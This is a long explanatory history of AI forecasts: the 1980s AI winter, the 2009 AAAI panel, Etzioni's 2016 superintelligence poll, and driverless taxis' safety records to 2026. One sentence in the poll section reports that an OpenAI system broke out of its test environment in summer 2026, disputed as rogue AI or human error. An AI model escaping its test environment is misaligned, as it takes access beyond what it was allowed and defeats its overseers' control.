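The other way was *machine learning*. Autor's example was recognising a chair. A programmer might require legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back, and a looser definition would let in tables. A learning program needs no definition, because it works out from many labelled pictures which features make an object likely to be a chair. Autor doubted how far this would go, because a chair is something people built to sit on, and he thought a program might not discover that purpose from pictures alone. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but anyone who considers the human body can tell that it would make a poor seat. He also reported that some computer scientists expected machine learning to be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

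He and his co-authors had already raised both ideas in footnotes to the 2003 paper. They noted that a controlled environment can replace flexibility and that neural networks were under development, but added that such software had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

The two routes have very different implications for general intelligence. If a car succeeds because engineers have mapped the streets, much of the intelligence is theirs, and the car has gained nothing that would help it in an unmapped town, let alone with a legal brief. That kind of success is almost no evidence about strong AI. Learning is stronger evidence, because the same training method can work on chairs, speech and steering, even when each trained program does only one of these things. Autor's doubt about purposes also looks much weaker now, since current models trained on text and images can explain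 why a traffic cone makes a poor seat. The doubt about rare exceptions remained serious for driving, where mishandling a single exception can kill someone.

### The mistake in the argument

The left-turn example supports the view that driving is beyond computers only if each of these steps follows from the one before:

1. Drivers cannot state the rules they follow.
2. Programmers therefore cannot write rules that do the job.
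3. No computer can therefore do the job.

The first statement is true, but the second does not follow, because a machine can use different rules from a person's. Three years after the book appeared, Boss crossed moving traffic by calculating the gap it needed with a formula its programmers had given it. Human drivers do not make this calculation, and could not make it accurately without lasers and radar to measure distance and speed. Autor, Levy and Murnane had themselves warned in 2003 against assuming that a machine must copy everything a worker does. Cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work, although they could not check a signature or make conversation.

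The third statement does not follow from the second, because programmers do not have to write the rules. Levy and Murnane accepted this for mortgages, where an applicant's history arrives as fourteen items. A street scene does not arrive as a short list, and in 2004 it was reasonable to doubt that statistical methods could handle one. But this was a judgement about existing methods, and it needed evidence about how quickly they were improving. The fact that the rules were "hard to imagine" was weak evidence, since a learning program can find rules that nobody has imagined.

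### Driving jobs after the forecasts

In early 2015 McAfee told Mangu-Ward that, if regulation allowed, a highly capable autonomous vehicle would easily arrive within five to ten years, and that many people who drove for a living would then face automation. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up, but the number of truck drivers had grown. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2010 and about 2 million in 2023, when nearly every truck still had a person at the wheel.

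The 2003 prediction that computers would have little effect on truck drivers therefore held for two decades, although the reason behind it was wrong. Employment also depends on how much freight there is to move, what an automated truck costs and where the law allows it. Many drivers secure loads, inspect their vehicles and deal with customers as well as drive, and a company that automates the driving still needs someone to do the rest.

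## How AI researchers' opinion changed between 2009 and 2016

Economists changed their minds about computers when Google's driverless car appeared on public roads. AI researchers, some of whom had built such cars, changed theirs a little later and for different reasons. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers was still sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts about AI and wanted to reassure the public. Researchers were cautious largely because they had learned from the second AI winter to promise little. About five years later, one of the panel's two chairs reported that more of the field saw human-level AI as approaching, mainly because programs had begun to recognise speech and images.

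### The warning of 1984

In 1984 the American professional association for AI, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held its annual conference in Austin, Texas. Money was plentiful. Large companies were setting up AI groups, DARPA had just started its Strategic Computing programme, and the Japanese government was funding a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would converse and reason. One session asked whether expectations had risen too high. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985).

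Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case set five years ahead. Strategic Computing would collapse as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", Japan would give up, start-ups would fail and big companies would lose interest. Nobody would get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", but he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely.

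Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He thought press coverage made no difference but that the opinion of big business did, because it influences what the government favours. Exxon, Xerox and others had set up AI groups, often with staff who had little training beyond reading a book on the subject. Schank expected these groups to disappoint, and expected company presidents to complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He included himself among those who had promised too much. A colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him about it ten years earlier. Schank had answered that he could do what he planned in ten years, but he now doubted that fifty would be enough.

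Some later histories attribute the warning to Schank and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, but John McDermott argued against it. He had built R1, an expert system that worked out which components a customer's computer order needed. He thought that customers who got a useful program, even one less useful than they had hoped, would become better informed and keep paying. When an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than R1, John McDermott could name several, but he did not know how much they were used or how much money they saved.

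### The winter of the late 1980s

Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario turned out to be a good forecast. By 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI. Many of their expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the programming language American AI researchers preferred. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. By the early 1990s most of the firms that made them had failed, and Texas Instruments had left the business. By then DARPA had also cut its AI budget and stopped demonstrating its driverless vehicle. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

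The programs themselves were part of the trouble. R1, later called XCON, had saved its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million over six years. But it could not learn, so people had to revise its rules whenever the products changed, which became too expensive. As Dreyfus would have expected, expert systems could also make absurd mistakes in cases their programmers had not foreseen.

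Researchers renamed their work informatics, machine learning, knowledge-based systems or computational intelligence. The new name was often more accurate, since a statistician who sorted loan applications was not trying to build a mind. It also helped researchers raise money, because funders associated the old one with broken promises. The stigma persisted in 2006. Some people in Pittsburgh thought that even the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances with investors, even though two robots from the city's Carnegie Mellon University had finished minutes behind Stanley in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge.

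A winter in funding does not have to mean fewer researchers. During the winter of the 1970s, membership of the main American computing society's AI group had nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. What changed more was the kind of work that brought grants and jobs. Funders who felt misled wanted results they could check, and from the late 1980s DARPA paid for speech recognition on those terms. Competing teams received the same recordings, and a government laboratory scored their programs by the *word error rate*,

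(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the program got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the speaker actually said. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has made one substitution and one insertion in six words, an error rate of 33 per cent.

A sponsor can see whether that number is falling. No comparable number existed for general intelligence, so a young researcher working on it would have had little to show a hiring committee. Schank noticed the beginnings of this in 1984. He had heard that the conference was accepting only completed work, and he feared that researchers would have nowhere to present unformed ideas.

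The new habits protected the field from promises like Simon's, but they also made it hard to tell what researchers believed. A researcher who never mentioned strong AI might have thought it was impossible or centuries away, or might only have worried that discussing it would hurt their career.

### The people who kept the original goal

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about making machines that could really think was seen as a "nutcase". The science journalist George Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026). Goertzel has a stake in this account because he was one of the outsiders whom later events favoured, but it fits how other researchers named their projects.

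He and others who wanted to return to the field's original ambition formed a community. They held a workshop near Washington in 2006 and the first AGI conference in Memphis in March 2008. They expected machines to reach the human level and then pass it, because they saw no reason to think evolution had stopped at the maximum possible intelligence. Mainstream researchers still regarded them as a separate group. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) described AGI as a specialised area, unlike most AI research, which aimed at single tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms.

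Nils Nilsson, a more established figure, made a similar appeal in 2005. He had helped to prove the theorem about shortest routes that Needham cited against Lighthill, and had written to the British research council in AI's defence. His article in the association's magazine was titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* In a passage that the Foresight Institute later quoted, he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". The machine would have to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably.

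This gave strong AI a numerical measure of progress, which it had lacked since the AI winter. AGI researchers later adopted it as a practical target because they thought human intelligence was too varied for any detailed scale. However, a thousand narrow programs, each written for one occupation, would score as well as one general machine. Nilsson saw this weakness and argued for building a single system that people could teach as they teach an apprentice, instead of automating one job after another.

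### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, both well known for work on machine learning; Oren Etzioni, who later conducted a poll on superintelligence; and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 desert race. Nobody from the new AGI conferences was on the list.

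AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible successes, including machines that matched or surpassed human abilities, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them. Those fears drew on the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an *intelligence explosion*. If a machine could design a better machine than itself, the better machine could do the same, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had called the point at which this transforms the world a "singularity", and Ray Kurzweil had popularised the word.

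After some months of e-mails and telephone calls, panel members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, to agree on rules for altering genes. But in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) saw little similarity in the circumstances. The biologists had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and mentioned a forthcoming film of Kurzweil's book.

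The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these questions, under David McAllester, suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and distinguish its possible forms, since no one can estimate its probability without a clear definition.

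Members worried more about nearer-term problems. They discussed malicious software that might learn about its victims and use what it learned, who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and programs that display feelings they do not have. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly.

The interim report is limited evidence about strong AI. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities or count of who agreed. A person could also doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect a human-level machine within thirty years, if they thought its successors would improve slowly because they would need new chips and long experiments. AAAI had set up a focus group on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but the corresponding part of the interim report has a heading about shorter-term challenges and contains no dates.

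Thrun went to Asilomar fifteen months after six cars had finished DARPA's course through traffic. The report attributes no opinion to any single member, so his view is unknown, but success in driving had plainly not overcome the scepticism of the panel as a whole. There were reasonable grounds for that scepticism, since Boss and Stanley depended on rules that programmers had written and on routes that DARPA had supplied. They had shown that a large team could solve one hard problem with great effort, but solving the next would require another team.

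### Selman's explanation and the "blind" car

About five years after the panel, Selman gave a talk on how opinion had changed. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Since then, he wrote, there had been a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". He listed several causes, the most important being that, after more than fifty years, "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)".

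Perception mattered so much because researchers had spent decades writing programs that planned, searched, reasoned and weighed decisions, and had assumed that information about the world would somehow reach those programs. A planning program for a warehouse, for example, needs a list of the boxes and their locations. As long as a person had to type in the list, the planner was only a laboratory exercise. Once a camera and a recognition program could produce the list, the planner could control a robot. Many other techniques had lacked such input for years, and they too could now be used in robots. One advance could therefore change researchers' expectations about methods that had not themselves improved.

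Selman's example of the old situation was Stanley, which he said had driven "blind" in 2005. This is not literally true, because Stanley used lasers and a camera to find its way, and it might have lost the race without the camera.

The remark makes sense if seeing means recognising things. Stanley's software judged only whether the ground was drivable and had no category for a bush, a fence post or a cow. Boss, two years later, was little better at telling kinds of object apart. Both cars had succeeded largely by avoiding the problem of recognition that had held up the rest of the field, which helps to explain why Thrun's colleagues at Asilomar could admire them without changing their view of AI.

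Selman also credited deep neural networks with making machine perception work. Their central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took this as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's long-held view that progress in AI was limited mainly by hardware. He added that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This was an awkward admission from a chair of the 2009 panel, because if leading researchers did not foresee the most important development in their field three years ahead, they had less reason to be comfortable about the longer term than they supposed.

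Selman's "a good fraction" is an impression, and he was becoming more involved with the question himself. In 2015 he won part of a $10 million donation by Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial, to study whether and when superintelligence might be possible. But other researchers had also changed their views. In 2009 worries about AI had come mostly from outside the field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico. According to *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), it brought builders of AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics. In its listing for the conference, the institute names Selman alongside Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

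### Watson, speech, ImageNet and AlphaGo

Four results did much to change the mood, although the last came after Selman's slides.

| Year | System and task | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Watson (IBM), the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | $77,147 | $24,000 and $21,600 for two human champions |
| 2011 | Microsoft's deep network, transcribing telephone conversations | 16.1% of words wrong | 23.6% for the standard method with the same training data |
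| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto), naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 15.3% error | 26.2% for the runner-up |
| 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind), Go | 4 games won | 1 game won by Lee Sedol |

Watson answered clues full of puns and allusions, which had seemed unsuited to computers. It ran many searches through some 200 million pages of stored text and collected hundreds of possible answers. It then rated each one with more than a hundred scoring methods, for instance by checking whether a date or place fitted. A formula fitted to past questions combined the scores into a confidence score, and Watson pressed its buzzer only when that was high enough. Its winnings overstate its lead in knowledge, because it was also very quick on the buzzer. In one final round, where every player had to answer, it wrongly answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities".

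The speech result came from replacing the part of an existing system that estimates, for each hundredth of a second of sound, which speech sound the talker is making. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft trained a deep network to do this on 309 hours of telephone calls. The older statistical method needed about 2,000 hours to come close to the same accuracy. In October 2016 another Microsoft team reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent on the same test, level with the professional transcribers it had hired for comparison. The test used calls between two people on a set topic, and speech in a noisy room would have been harder.

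ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by workers hired over the internet. The 2012 contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses at the main object in each new picture, and it made an error if all five were wrong. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, made about 42 per cent fewer errors than the second-placed team's program.

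AlexNet was a *convolutional* network, the same general type that Yann LeCun had used for reading cheques. Its first layer slid small filters across the picture, each of which responded to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer detected combinations of the patterns found by the layer before, and the eighth and last gave a score to each category. Training set the content of every filter, so nobody had to describe an ear or a wheel. The network had about 60 million connection strengths to adjust, roughly 12,000 times as many as the 4,950 in Pomerleau's road-following network, and training took nearly a week on two graphics chips made for video games. This comparison is the best argument for Moravec's view of hardware. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for a person who had practised on the categories.

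*AlphaGo* faced the combinatorial explosion in a worse form than chess. With about 250 legal moves a turn, looking four moves ahead means

250⁴ = 3,906,250,000

final positions, some 2,600 times as many as in chess. DeepMind trained one network on 30 million positions from games between people, so that it learned which moves a strong player would consider, and improved it by self-play. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The search could then ignore most moves and judge a position without playing the game to its end. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, had guessed that beating a top professional on even terms might take another ten years. It took less than two.

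Watson and AlphaGo do not fit Selman's explanation well, because neither had to perceive anything. Watson received each clue as a text file, and a person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Selman had listed Watson separately, as an example of what a large engineering team could do. Ten years after his first account, Selman described in *The State of AI* (2024) a "deep learning revolution" from about 2012 that had transformed vision, translation, decision-making and language. This later explanation is better. Deep learning succeeded first in perception, but the change looked general because the same method spread across unrelated problems.

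Each of the four systems was still narrow. AlphaGo, for example, could not name the objects in a photograph, as AlexNet could. A later experiment by Selman shows how uneven such a system's ability can be. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he described training a network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Earlier planning programs had managed solutions of about a hundred pushes, while the network solved puzzles that needed 1,500 to 2,000. But it had no general concept of a corner. A human beginner learns within a minute that a box pushed into a corner is stuck, whereas the network avoided only the corners that had caused trouble in training and would push a box into any other.

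Selman nevertheless thought in 2021 that AGI was perhaps 20 to 25 years away and almost inevitable. He was persuaded because artificial neurons, which many researchers had considered far too simple to do what real neurons do, were apparently good enough. He had also learned never to say that deep learning could not do something, because a few years later it could. In his earlier slides, he had wondered whether programs would master common sense, using an example from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People interpret "it" as the table, and current language models now do too.

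### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

Peter Norvig of Google remarked that outrage at AI's failure had suddenly turned into outrage at its possible success. Much of the new concern followed *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic if its goals were wrong. Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Bostrom and the press were exaggerating. He objected in particular to the surveys Bostrom had cited, and commissioned his own.

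AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a one-question poll that AAAI sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AAAI names fellows for long and significant contributions to the field. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied.

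| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

According to Walsh, the respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints some of the fellows' comments. One expected it to take centuries, "but not never". Another pointed out that programs could beat people at single tasks, but that the world is not neatly divided into single problems.

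Russell had answered the poll, and he objected to Etzioni's use of his answer. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply written with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, he explained that he had chosen "more than 25 years" but was still worried. Etzioni had not asked about danger, but Bostrom had asked about it in his survey, and more than half of the much-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome.

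Dafoe and Russell also denied that a risk can be dismissed because it is distant, since by the same reasoning governments could ignore the worst effects of climate change. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and thought that the researchers in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. To show how much a headline could distort the numbers, Dafoe and Russell suggested one of their own, that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligent AI inevitable.

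They were right about their main point, that a poll about when something will happen cannot show whether people think it dangerous, because a respondent can expect it to take a long time and still be worried. Their other arguments vary in strength. They recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it does not help decide which experts are wrong. The history of AI also has examples of experts who were too optimistic, such as Simon, who promised that machines would do any human work by 1985.

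Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom. He defended the aim of settling such questions with data, and was content for the rest to be settled over time.

Walsh thought it hard to draw many conclusions from an ambiguous question with such broad answers. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000, and "never" might mean that superintelligence is impossible or only that people will choose not to build it. Most of the fellows doubted that superintelligence would arrive soon, but at most a quarter doubted that it was possible. Nobody had asked them the same question in 2009, so the poll cannot show how far opinion had moved. It does suggest that the change Selman described was modest. Researchers had become more willing to discuss human-level AI and to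 expect it eventually, but in March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's victory, none of the eighty fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. No machine had met Bostrom's definition when that period ended in March 2026.

Etzioni was still arguing about the risks in October 2026, when he debated the MIT physicist Max Tegmark on video. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, reports that an OpenAI system had broken out of its test environment that summer, and that the two disagreed over whether to call this rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs.

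## Driverless taxis: forecasts and results, 2015 to 2026

Forecasts about driverless cars were much bolder than what most AI researchers said about general intelligence in the same years. Between 2013 and 2019, carmakers, entrepreneurs and journalists promised cars without drivers within a few years, and nearly all were wrong about the date. But part of what they promised did arrive. By late 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, was giving about half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff still help the cars, and the company and its critics disagree about whether the service is really driverless.

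### The forecasts and their outcomes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most have the form "NET 2021", meaning the event will happen no earlier than 2021. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints the original wording. The table lists his main predictions about taxis alongside other people's.

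| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Commercially viable driverless cars by 2020 | Nissan was selling only driver assistance in 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Very few cars could work without a driver |
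| Ford, 2016 | Taxis with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A restricted driverless taxi service in one major US city, NET 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Wider services in 10 major US cities, NET 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026 |
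| Brooks, January 2018 | Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, NET 2028 | Waymo had 15 cities in December 2026 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, NET 2032 | Waymo had something close to this by the end of 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; a small supervised service began in 2025 |
| Chris Urmson, 2019 | Driverless cars spread gradually over 30 to 50 years | Open until at least 2049 |

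Business Insider counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver, so its forecast was less extreme than its headline. Musk's forecasts cannot be read that way. Urmson changed his mind more than anyone else in the table. In March 2015, when he led Google's project, he said his team was determined that his son, then 11, would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. By 2019 he was running his own company, Aurora, and expected the change to driverless cars to take decades.

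Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had target years up to 2025, and by his count none had come true by the end of 2025. He chose the list himself and applies a strict standard, but the forecasts in the table support the same conclusion. McAfee's early 2015 forecast of five to ten years was a better guess.

### Rare situations and two serious accidents

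The forecasters could see that cars already handled ordinary traffic. They underestimated how much work remained after that, because unusual events are individually rare but come in enormous variety. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. It then meets one of them every

100,000,000 / 10,000 = 10,000 miles,

which is less than a year's driving for an average American. Testers who drive a million miles will see about 100 such events, nearly all different, and will learn nothing about the other 9,900 kinds. An engineer who fixes one kind removes only a ten-thousandth of the problem.

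A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when programmers leave out a case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove, and the safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its self-driving business to Aurora in 2020.

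In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors halted the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

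The authorities' order to take robotaxis off the streets applied to Cruise. Waymo kept driving, and by May 2024 it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. Many people still judged the whole industry by Cruise's troubles. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) prematurely described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the order came, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be close.

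Waymo's cars also meet strange situations, such as one Brooks describes from November 2025 on the steep street where he lives. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the truck's side, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed away, and it tried twice more before turning round. He thinks any human driver would have understood that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have found another route.

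### The number of miles needed to show safety

Even a company whose cars handle rare events well needs a long time to show it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate *r* as human drivers, the chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is

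e^(−*rn*).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so *n* must be

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs during the test, that distance rises to about 435 million miles. Miles driven with old software also count for less after an update, so a company that keeps improving its cars never quite finishes the test.

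Waymo reached 271 million driverless miles in June 2026. Its cars have been in a few fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. There have been too few deaths so far to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they allow a reliable comparison much sooner.

### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

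Remote assistance lets a company run cars that cannot yet handle every unusual situation themselves. In such a situation, the car sends camera images to a worker, who answers a question or suggests what to do. Brooks gives the example of telling a car to ignore a dead traffic light. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Only a separate American team that deals with crashes can move a stopped car. Tesla allows its remote workers more control, and acknowledged in a reply to Markey, quoted by TechYes, that they sometimes pilot its cars at up to 10 miles an hour.

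According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. That is enough only if the cars ask for help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut across much of San Francisco put out the traffic lights at many junctions. California law requires drivers to treat such a junction as an all-way stop, and Waymo's software could do this. But under a precaution the company had added in its early days, a car at a dark signal might ask a person to confirm that its choice was safe.

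The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. If 20 assistants are free and each request takes two minutes, they can answer 10 requests a minute. If 12 a minute come in, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 12 minutes for an answer. With one sixth fewer requests, no lasting queue would form, so a system like this can work in several small power cuts and then fail badly in a large one. The waiting cars also blocked junctions, which held up other traffic, including more Waymos. The company eventually suspended the service and had its cars park.

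Waymo's representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later reported in a filing that emergency workers had twice moved a car by hand during the worst of the power cut. Its remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions. Brooks compares the human check to a debugging feature left in a finished product. His criticism is fair, since the cars could mostly manage the junctions and the check caused much of the trouble.

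How often the cars need help is harder to establish. Markey asked seven companies, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports his finding that none of them would say. Senator Markey's office (2026) called this a "stunning lack of transparency". In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed the rate to be once every few miles. That resembles what *The New York Times* had reported about Cruise in 2023, but official figures for Waymo are much lower. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the company's reports to the California regulator for July to September 2026. They list 161,824 stops with remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or one every

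33,300,000 / 161,824 ≈ 206 miles.

This averages about 73 an hour across the state. The figure may leave out requests that staff answered while the car was still moving. It may also include stops where the car would have managed without help, as Waymo pointed out in its filing. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a car would still travel about 20 miles between requests.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) assumes that robotaxis will have remote helpers and thinks critics should instead ask whether car and helper together are acceptably safe. Crash records are direct evidence on that question, because the cars had remote assistance available throughout.

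### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its own comparison between its cars and human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Up to June 2026 its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, whoever was at fault. Its estimate for average human drivers on similar streets is 3.77, so the reduction is

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82 per cent.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human rate from police reports. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and they raise the total because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

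The largest reduction in the number of injury crashes was at junctions, the setting of Levy and Murnane's left turn against oncoming traffic. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Many of these were probably other drivers running into a Waymo, which its software can do less to prevent.

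In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check on Waymo's study of its own cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places, and in 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The research paper, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

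The two studies agree closely on injuries overall, but results for single cities vary. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash there, and Waymo's weighting matters more in a city where risk varies so much from street to street. In Austin, where IIHS had few crashes to count, it found 4 per cent more reportable crashes.

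Both results support the view that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and half-asleep drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where its cars had their worst difficulties in 2026. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for Zoox or Tesla.

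### The position in late 2026

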